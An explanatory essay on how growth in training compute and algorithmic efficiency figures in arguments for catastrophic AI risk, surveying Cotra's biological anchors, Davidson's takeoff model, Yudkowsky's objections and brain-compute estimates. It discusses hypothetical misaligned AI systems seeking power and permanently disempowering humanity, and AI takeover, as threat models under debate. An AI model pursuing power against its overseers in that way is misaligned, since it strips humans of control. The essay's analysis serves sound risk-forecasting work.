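# The Role of Compute and Algorithmic Efficiency in Arguments for Catastrophic AI Risk

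## What compute and algorithmic efficiency are, and where they enter the argument for catastrophe

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers can get from a given amount of compute. As methods improve, they need less compute to reach the same capability. Both appear in arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as the death of a large part of humanity or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Some writers think the supply of chips largely determines when that danger could arrive. Others focus on new algorithms, which could let developers get much more capability from the chips already in data centres, and some think the danger depends on other factors entirely.

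### Compute and its three uses

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the count to a distance, which takes more or less time to travel depending on the vehicle. The count for a particular model is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. In *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, the research institute Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, whose developer reported about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of the maximum. At 30 percent, the run comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about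 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 60,000 times as much.

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute runs the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers, or weights. Experimental compute runs trials of new methods. Inference compute runs the finished model, whether it is answering customers' questions or doing research for the developer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the three as separate inputs because a shortage of any one could slow progress. More training compute raises capability directly, while experimental and inference compute help researchers, human or artificial, find better algorithms.

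Most published figures cover only the final training run, which produces the named model, but that run accounts for a small part of research and development compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared estimated training costs with the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. At OpenAI in 2024, they took 9.6 percent of about $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. The sample is only three companies, and the shares measure spending, not computing operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of operations is probably lower than their share of spending.

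OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took a tenth of the research and development half, they used roughly a twentieth of the company's compute. A claim that "compute" is growing or about to run short is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which use it refers to.

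Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in final training runs for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this growth by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. The world's total AI computing capacity, for all uses, has grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

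The fivefold figure looks more precise than the data behind it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest models, and Stanford HAI cautions that comparisons between recent American and Chinese models rely on compute figures that the American developers have not reported. Outsiders therefore have to estimate training compute. If they know a model's size and the amount of training data, they can calculate the number of operations, which for the usual kind of language model is about six times the number of parameters (the weights) times the number of pieces of text processed. If they know the hardware, they can use the same method as for ImageGPT. When neither is known, Epoch AI bases its estimate on how much compute models with similar benchmark scores used. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates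 when studying how compute affects benchmark scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence, expecting a "confident" value to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 31. Its figure for GPT-4 is speculative and draws on secondhand reporting. If growth is fivefold a year, a factor of 31 equals more than two years of growth. Errors of that size partly cancel in a long trend, provided they are not all in the same direction, but they matter a great deal over short periods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that Epoch's 90 percent interval for growth from 2022 to 2024 alone ran from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

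The fivefold annual growth rate is a reasonable average for the period since 2020, but a weak guide to what closed developers are doing now. OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. The largest known training run is for Grok 4, a 2025 model, and another year on trend would have produced a run five times as large. Developers may not have done such a run, or one may have done it and kept the details private, and public data can't show which.

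### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If a model of some fixed ability took 100 units of compute last year and takes 25 today, efficiency has risen fourfold. One simple measure they offer is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. By 2026 that time had fallen by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year. Estimates for modern capabilities vary widely. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since the definition counts savings from cleaner or better-chosen training data as well as from new model designs.

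Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the raw compute a developer would have needed to get today's result with the methods of some starting year, when efficiency is set at 1. If training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12 times in one year, 144 times in two and 1,728 times in three. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the growth can be divided fairly between them: compute contributes log 4 / log 12, or 56 percent, and efficiency the other 44 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does the same calculation with factors of 4.5 and 3 and gets over tenfold growth a year. Anthropic informally estimates that refinements after the main training run contribute another factor of 3, which brings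 the total above thirtyfold.

The formula assumes that an efficiency gain is the same for a small training run as for a huge one, which may well be wrong. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning they save more compute at large scale than at small scale. With such methods, the two factors are no longer separable, because a developer who only buys more chips will also appear to have become more efficient. In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI considers this a plausible source of much of the measured efficiency growth.

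In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and the small model comes close to the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. That counts as a big gain in efficiency, but, as Epoch AI points out, it does not let anyone exceed the capability the large model had already reached. An efficiency gain can thus reduce the compute needed for an existing capability without bringing a new one closer, and these are separate effects in arguments about risk.

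### The argument in premises

Writers who expect a catastrophe from AI disagree about a good deal, but a common form of the argument has five premises.

1. Developers will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that confers great power, such as science, engineering, military and political strategy, and persuasion.
2. They will do so soon, or the capability will arrive suddenly, before governments and other institutions have adapted.
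3. Some of these systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend (misalignment), or people will use them to do harm (misuse).
4. Safeguards will fail in at least some cases.
5. The resulting harm could be catastrophic.

Not every version of the argument includes the premise about speed. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues premise by premise for one kind of catastrophe, in which misaligned systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later matched its claims to those premises, from advanced capability through misalignment to power-seeking. Carlsmith says that the main arguments do not require the systems to be developed within a particular period, and puts less weight than some other writers on a very rapid escalation of capability. If that is right, a chip shortage or a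 stall in algorithmic progress would postpone the danger without refuting the argument.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* attributes much of the risk to speed. It warns that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. People would have to deal with new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship and possible AI takeover in quick succession, while human deliberation and institutional timetables would hardly speed up. In its example of history running ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Slower growth in compute or algorithmic efficiency would weaken this argument considerably, because institutions would have more time to respond.

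In the five premises, compute and efficiency directly affect when a dangerous capability arrives, how suddenly it arrives, and how many actors can reach it.

Compute and algorithmic efficiency enter the argument most simply through timing. Suppose that some dangerous capability takes 1,000 times today's effective compute. If compute grows fourfold each year and efficiency threefold, developers reach it in about 2.8 years. They would need 5 years if only compute grew, and 6.3 if only efficiency did. These calculations assume that each factor can grow without the other, which is doubtful because the gains from some algorithms depend on scale. The figure of 1,000 is also invented, and nobody knows the real threshold or whether there is a single one.

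Progress can be fast without being sudden. Twelvefold growth every year is very fast, but it is regular, so forecasters can extrapolate it. A surprise requires a break in the trend, which compute and efficiency could produce in two ways. The first is a hardware overhang, in which more computing power exists than a new algorithm needs. Whoever finds the algorithm can use all of that computing power at once, and capability jumps. The second is what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up while human labour, training compute and all other outside inputs stay fixed. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving AI software at an increasing pace, would be an example. How abrupt progress looks also depends on how it is measured. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, Epoch AI finds that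 the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, even as the inputs to AI multiplied.

Larger training runs reduce the number of actors who can train frontier models, because the cost of a frontier run is rising by a factor of 3.5 a year and few organisations can afford it. Gains in algorithmic efficiency have the opposite effect, since they let more actors reach a given capability. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three years. By Epoch AI's figures, chips also deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, and the two trends together would cut the price of that capability roughly ninetyfold over those three years. The worry, as Epoch AI describes it, is that soon after the best models become good enough to help a novice make a biological weapon, novices might be able to train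 such models themselves.

That worry depends on whether improvements in method spread. A follower who learns what works can skip much of the expensive experimentation, and Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their three companies. MiniMax, which trails the frontier, put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs than OpenAI did. Z.ai also trails, but its share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. An actor could also steal a trained model's weights and avoid most of the compute needed to develop one, regardless of algorithmic progress, because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

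None of this shows what goals a system will have. *Transformative AI and Compute* observes that compute varies along more or less one dimension, and its author sees no way to make a system safe using compute alone. By contrast, researchers could in principle design an algorithm to understand and follow human intent. But algorithmic *efficiency* is also only a number, and two training methods with the same efficiency could produce systems with quite different goals.

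The premise of misalignment is debated in its own literature. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds significant obstacles to the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue their goals to a catastrophic degree. It notes that a leading theorem treats power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and that an agent could seek power in this sense out of a selfless wish to benefit humanity. Any reply from defenders of the claim will have to concern goals and the meaning of power, because growth rates for chips or algorithms would not settle the dispute.

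Compute and efficiency affect misalignment, misuse and safeguards indirectly. If capability arrives early, researchers have less time to learn how to control it. If it arrives suddenly, they may be unable to test safeguards on weaker systems first. If many actors have it, one careless or malicious group may be enough to cause a catastrophe. In each case, the harm still requires a harmful goal or a failed safeguard.

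### What "decisive" can mean

People who argue over whether compute or algorithms are "decisive" often mean different things by the word. They may mean that a factor is *necessary* for a conclusion (the conclusion fails without it), *sufficient* for it (the factor alone guarantees it), or the *largest contributor* to the outcome.

Every AI system needs some compute and some algorithm, but people disagree about whether arguments for catastrophe require *further growth* in either one. The answer depends on the conclusion being argued for. The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years might well require more compute than exists today, while the claim that AI could one day cause a catastrophe might hold even if both stopped growing for a long time, as Carlsmith's argument does.

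Neither compute nor algorithmic efficiency is sufficient for catastrophe, because neither determines what AI systems aim at or whether safeguards hold. One of them could still be sufficient for a particular capability. For example, a person might believe that enough compute, applied to today's methods, would produce AI that outperforms human scientists, and also believe that such AI would be harmless.

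In the worked example, compute accounted for 56 percent of the growth in effective compute, and efficiency accounted for the other 44 percent. The 56 percent does not measure compute's share of the risk, because effective compute bears on capability, which is only one of the argument's five premises. Progress could also continue after compute stops growing, since efficiency gains might continue or even speed up. Even if compute drove most of the progress so far, concluding that there is no danger without more compute requires a further argument that efficiency cannot make up the difference.

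Five views compete over how much compute and algorithmic efficiency matter:

- Computing power sets the date: dangerous capability arrives when developers can afford enough compute, so the growth of compute is the best guide to when.
- The right algorithm is decisive and the hardware for it already exists, so capability could jump with little warning once someone finds it.
- AI-written software could run ahead on fixed hardware, with each improvement in AI's ability to do research bringing the next one sooner.
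- Scarce compute and diminishing returns to research will hold AI back, and will keep any such acceleration weak or short.
- Neither factor decides the risk, which depends mainly on what AI systems aim at, who controls them and how well safeguards work.

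## The view that computing power sets the date

Some forecasters expect dangerous AI to arrive roughly when developers can afford enough compute to train it. To estimate the date, they need to know how much compute such a system would take and how fast the affordable amount is growing.

Compute appeals to forecasters partly because they can measure it. They can count operations and chips, but they have no comparable unit for the quality of an idea or a dataset. *Transformative AI and Compute* says compute is probably the easiest input to AI progress to estimate, and its dataset of 57 models shows fairly regular growth. The compute used in final training runs doubled every 18 months before 2012 and every 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021. Epoch AI finds a similar doubling time, 5.2 months, for frontier language models since 2020.

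The rate still depends on which years and models a forecaster chooses. In 2018, OpenAI researchers studied the largest training runs since 2012 and found that compute doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, compute grows almost twelvefold a year, compared with less than fourfold at a doubling time of 6.2 months. Forecasts that extrapolated the faster rate would soon have been far too high. By mid-2021, only three systems in the larger dataset had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero, which had used the most in OpenAI's analysis.

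Capability has also risen with compute. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that researchers who build human knowledge into their systems gain in the short term, then lose to general methods that can use more computing power. The "strong scaling hypothesis" goes further, holding that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can get ever more sophisticated behaviour by training larger versions of it. The step from the language model GPT-2 to its much larger successor GPT-3 was early evidence for this. *Transformative AI and Compute* also cites a 2016 survey that asked leading AI researchers how much less progress they would have expected if computing costs had fallen more slowly. The median answer was 50 percent, and the researchers rated no other factor, including algorithmic progress, as more important. However, the survey measured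 only opinion and predates large language models.

### Matching machines to brains

The oldest forecasts of this kind compared computers with the human brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the best understood part of the brain, to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and expected human-level AI around the same time. In 2001, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023.

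In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, retold both forecasts in a dialogue with imagined versions of the forecasters. He credited Moravec with getting the hardware half of his prediction right, since supercomputers reached 10¹³ operations per second in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

If machines match the computing power of a biological brain but not its abilities, they probably lack the necessary algorithms. Moravec also counted only the compute needed to *run* a brain-like machine, not the much larger amount needed to train one. The best-known later forecast tried to correct this omission.

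### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, released her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) with a warning that its numbers were still very much in flux. She wanted to know when developers could train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
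2. Lower that requirement each year to allow for algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
3. Raise the amount of compute that a developer can afford each year, as computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it.
4. For each year, work out the probability that the requirement has fallen within what a developer can afford.

The first step was the hardest, because nobody had trained a transformative system. Cotra used several biological quantities as "anchors" for her guess. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The highest is all the computation performed by animal brains over evolutionary history, more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes. Another anchor treats the size of the human genome as a guide to the number of parameters.

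The remaining anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computation as the human brain. The amount of computation needed to train it depends heavily on its "horizon", which is roughly how long the system has to act before it can learn whether it did well. Training takes far more computation if each example covers several years of activity than if it covers a few seconds. Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she divided 90 percent of her probability among all the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

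Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that Cotra's model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 percent chance by 2100. In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to 2040.

A simplified version of the calculation shows which inputs matter most:

years to wait = log (compute required ÷ compute available) ÷ log (yearly growth in effective compute)

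In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes the required increase in computing power as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold, and puts the growth that Cotra expected at 3.6 times a year. At that rate, the wait is about 21.6 years, and a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years. At 10.7 times a year, the wait falls to under 12 years. This calculation leaves out much of Cotra's model, which spreads the requirement over a vast range and arrives at a later median, but it shows why a modest error in the growth rate can matter more than a huge error in the estimated requirement.

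### Davidson's model of the crossing

Cotra's model gives the date at which developers pass a single threshold. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate 100 percent. On Open Philanthropy's website, he explains that "could readily automate" means that the AI can do the tasks and that there is enough computing power to run a copy for every human it would replace. He contrasts his measure with the one in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which begins only at human-level AI.

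Davidson assumes that the effective compute used in training determines what an AI system can do. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much of it as AI able to do 20 percent, and he interpolates to find the requirements in between. The speed of takeoff then depends on the width of this gap and on how fast effective compute grows while developers cross it. In slides titled *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he offers three cases, with a median gap slightly narrower than 10,000:

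| Case | Width of the gap | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | about 10 times | about 100 times | about 6 months |
| Median | about 3,000 times | about 20 times | about 3 years |
| Conservative | about 100 million times | about 3 times | about 16 years |

There are two reasons to expect a narrow gap. Among humans and animals, modest differences in brain size seem to go with large differences in intelligence, which suggests that AI could pass quickly through the human range. It is also hard to automate just a fifth of a job, so AI might have little economic effect until it can do nearly all of one. But the gap could be wide because the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, and AI suits some much better than others. These arguments leave the width uncertain, and Davidson's range runs from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million.

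In the decade before Davidson wrote, effective compute in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year. He expected it to grow about twentyfold a year during the crossing, because AI would make research on algorithms two or three times as fast, even as limits on budgets and chip supply slowed the growth in spending. In his median case, higher spending multiplies effective compute by about 2 each year, cheaper computing by 1.6 and better algorithms by 6.3. Algorithms therefore account for more than 60 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so although the model is called "compute-centric," most of the speed in this period comes from AI's contribution to software research.

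The model also includes feedback loops. As AI automates more tasks, it earns more money, attracts more investment, and speeds up work on chips and algorithms, all of which lead to better AI. Davidson thought it more likely than not that superintelligence would follow within 12 months of full automation, though he noted that a shortage of compute for experiments or the time needed to build chip factories could delay it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares the result to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without any sudden step but is too steep to ski down.

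Some of the model's simplifications make takeoff look faster than it might be. For example, Davidson assumes that companies deploy each new system immediately, and he leaves out the supply of training data. But he also assumes that capability improves smoothly, and a sudden jump could leave less time than the model predicts.

### From a date to a danger

Neither Cotra's model nor Davidson's includes a step in which AI harms someone, so an argument for catastrophic risk has to get its premises about goals, misuse and safeguards from other sources. Kurzweil drew similar curves and expected great benefits.

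For Cotra, the date matters mainly for how people should prepare. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she discussed her views on existential risk from AI and how the estimates should affect behaviour. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, summarised her report for general readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*. He argued that the sooner AI can automate the work that drives scientific progress, the sooner the world could change radically, and the more important it is to think now about how to make that go well.

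Davidson makes a more specific connection to danger by tying it to the speed of takeoff. In a fast takeoff, researchers have less time to study systems similar to the ones that could cause a catastrophe. There are also fewer early displays of what AI can do and fewer minor accidents, so governments are slower to get involved and rival developers find it harder to agree on precautions. One company or country can pull far ahead of the others before anyone responds. People would have 16 years to notice such problems and react in the conservative case, and 6 months in the aggressive case. If Davidson is right about these effects, anyone who misestimates the gap will misjudge how dangerous the transition is as well as how long it lasts.

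### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky accepts that hardware trends are fairly predictable, but denies that anyone can use them to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, will arrive. In his account, the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph only for the first, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to spoil the prediction.

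Yudkowsky thinks forecasters cannot use biology to work out how much computation AGI will need. The brain shows how much computation evolution needed with its own methods, which are very different from an engineer's. He compares the biological anchors to a forecast based on electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently. In his view, comparing their computation seems reasonable to forecasters only because they know so little about how brains or chips turn it into thought.

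He also argues that such forecasts tend to overestimate the computing power needed, because knowledge about AI accumulates and researchers will probably find a more efficient method than the one a forecaster assumes today. Averaging several estimates cannot remove a bias that they share. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Cotra's median fell almost exactly 30 years after her report. In an old joke in the field, which he credits to Charles Platt, people always predict strong AI 30 years from whenever they are speaking.

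Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress was meant to account for methods that need less compute. Yudkowsky tested it against history. If the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years, it should have fallen about fiftyfold from 2006 to 2021. Researchers in 2021 should then have been able to reproduce any recent result with 2006 techniques and fifty times the compute. He found that absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to publish ways of training networks with more than a few layers. His example is a good one because some discoveries make a task possible for the first time, which a steady rate of improvement cannot represent. Cotra had partly anticipated this difficulty by treating "breakthrough" progress, which takes a task from impossible to feasible, separately from steady improvement.

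Karnofsky's main reply, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was that Yudkowsky had misread the method's purpose. Cotra's report similarly argues that by the time developers can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. A new algorithm would only bring the date forward, so the estimate can still work as a rough upper limit.

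Yudkowsky answered that such a limit holds only if the brute-force approach works at all. He suspected that a much larger version of GPT, trained with the techniques of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since gone well past that level, but developers also changed their training methods, so this progress is evidence against his guess but does not refute it.

The reply about upper limits weakens the view considerably, because an upper limit of 2052 is consistent with AGI in 2030 or next year and so cannot reassure anyone who fears an early arrival. To get an actual date from compute, a forecaster still has to predict how fast algorithms will improve. Yudkowsky's expectation that a new method would arrive first belongs to a separate view, that the right algorithm is decisive.

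### Which inputs proved wrong

By the time Alexander wrote his retrospective in February 2026, most forecasts of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, well before Cotra's median. He compared her inputs, and Davidson's, with later data from Epoch AI. Both forecasters were close on how fast spending would rise and how fast computing would get cheaper. They left out the growing length of training runs, but their larger error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI estimated 3. Effective compute had therefore grown by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6, and on a logarithmic scale the algorithmic error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall.

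Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They trained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, and recorded how much compute that took. The most efficient needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for a system that did not exist, and that such a system might need progress on several separate problems at once.

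Alexander thinks the study was misleading. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, and later work found much faster gains on harder tasks at the frontier. Cotra's adjustment increased the error but accounted for the smaller part of it. Even the unadjusted halving time of 16 months implies efficiency gains of only about 1.7 times a year, far short of 3. The threefold rate is itself an estimate with wide error, though, and is much harder to check than spending or chip prices.

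Alexander drew partly on an earlier review, *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), which put newer numbers into Davidson's model. The first of John Crox's two changes raised the growth of effective compute from the model's original setting of about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times. (His figures differ somewhat from Alexander's, but both use threefold algorithmic progress.) That change alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

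Crox's second change was to lower the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². He judged that the best systems of 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate roughly 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research and development. In Davidson's model, going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so a little over five remained. This change alone moved the date to 2032.

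With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox considered the first change uncontroversial and the second debatable. He wrote that the true share of tasks AI could automate in 2024 might have been 0.25 percent or 15 percent, and that either would shift the forecast substantially. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030, and most included slower growth in compute.

Crox's requirement comes from a judgement about what existing AI can do, rather than directly from the brain. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar repair, keeping Cotra's framework but substituting his own estimates of the compute needed for AGI. Yudkowsky's criticism of biological comparisons seems to have held up better than his criticism of forecasting from compute in general.

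Alexander thinks the anchors did little damage because the very high and very low ones cancel out. Removing all but the most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes Cotra's result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* argues that this is far from reassuring. It compares Cotra's forecast to an economist's growth forecast that gives a 10 percent chance each to the return of Christ and the arrival of helpful aliens. Even if the two cancelled out, a prime minister would have good reason to doubt the rest of the forecast. Averaging helps when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but it is doubtful that computation in nematodes measures anything about training an AI system.

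The same essay argues that the link between training compute and capability has changed since Cotra wrote. Developers now let models use much more inference compute to reason before answering, which brought large gains without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Alexander considers the change too small to matter over a trillionfold distance. One commenter on the essay also defended Cotra, arguing that the extra reasoning had saved about two years of progress but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. If so, the gain was largely a one-time one, though a forecaster who watches only training runs would still have missed it.

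Some critics had noticed the weak point early. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist noted that Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came from a single paper on image classifiers. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, reran her model with different inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. He thought the original was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

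The faulty input may also not have been the real cause of the late date. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have largely settled the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again, without intending to deceive. There is no direct evidence for this, but the model left plenty of room for such changes. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in her adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

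Alexander and Crox could check the old growth rates against records of what happened. They could not check the compute requirement, because nobody had yet built an AI system that could do all human work. Their corrected dates of around 2030 agree with what many people in the field now expect, but Cotra's date also looked reasonable to many of her readers in 2020.

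## The view that the right algorithm is decisive and the hardware already exists

Alexander and Crox corrected the inputs to the compute forecasts but kept the assumption that capability rises steadily with effective compute. Other writers expect dangerous AI to arrive when somebody finds the right algorithm, and think the chips needed to run it already exist. If they are right, a graph of training compute could look ordinary until shortly before a disaster.

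### An idea instead of more chips

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called it "entirely pointless" to predict the arrival of AI by graphing Moore's Law, the long trend towards more transistors on each chip. He argued that the computing power needed depends on the algorithm, as he later did against Cotra's forecast. Much of his evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner.

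He also thinks that better algorithms made bigger brains more worthwhile. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If its algorithms had improved while extra thinking brought little benefit, evolution could have shrunk the brain to save energy, but brains grew instead. In his account, hardware still matters, but its value depends on the algorithm running on it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise argued that an intelligence explosion was likely once human-level AI existed, without assuming that Moore's Law would continue or that hardware determines progress in software.

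Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the hardware overhang that could result. If the software for human-level AI comes late, there may already be enough computing power to run a great many copies of it at high speed. An overhang can also affect training. Suppose a developer has the chips for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, and a researcher finds a method that reaches the same ability with 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer could then use the same chips to train a system with 500 times the effective compute.

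Bostrom also proposed a rough formula for the speed of progress:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In Davidson's model, progress becomes fast mainly because optimisation power grows. With a hardware overhang, progress can become fast because recalcitrance is low, since developers only have to run a good algorithm on machines they already own.

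### The argument from the brain

The human brain is the main reason to think that a much better algorithm exists. The argument runs as follows:

1. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from one person's limited experience.
2. Learning far more efficient than that of today's AI is therefore possible.
3. Existing computers may already exceed what such learning needs.
4. Capability could therefore jump when somebody finds the algorithm, before anyone has prepared.

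Humans' ability to learn from limited experience is better evidence for this view than the brain's 20-watt power use, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, points out in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026) that developers train a large language model on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data. His essay on the subject also gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, a grammatical language that children created without having been exposed to one.

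The third step requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and relied most on a count of the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that carry these signals. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain at any task, and saw less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

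Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format developers commonly use for AI. A data centre with 100,000 of them could perform about 10²⁰.

| FLOP per second needed to match one brain | Brains matched by one H100 | Brains matched by 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's main range) | 100 | 10 million |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough) | 1 | 100,000 |
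| 10¹⁷ (high end of his main range) | 1/100 | 1,000 |
| 10²¹ (unlikely to be too little) | 1/1,000,000 | 1/10 |

A large data centre could thus run at least one brain's worth of computation unless the true requirement is far above Carlsmith's main range. The claim about a single chip is much less secure, partly because chips rarely reach their peak speed and the comparison leaves out memory and data transfer speed. Carlsmith's other methods gave different answers. When he scaled up from neural networks that predict the retina's output, he got 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain, though he was very unsure of those figures.

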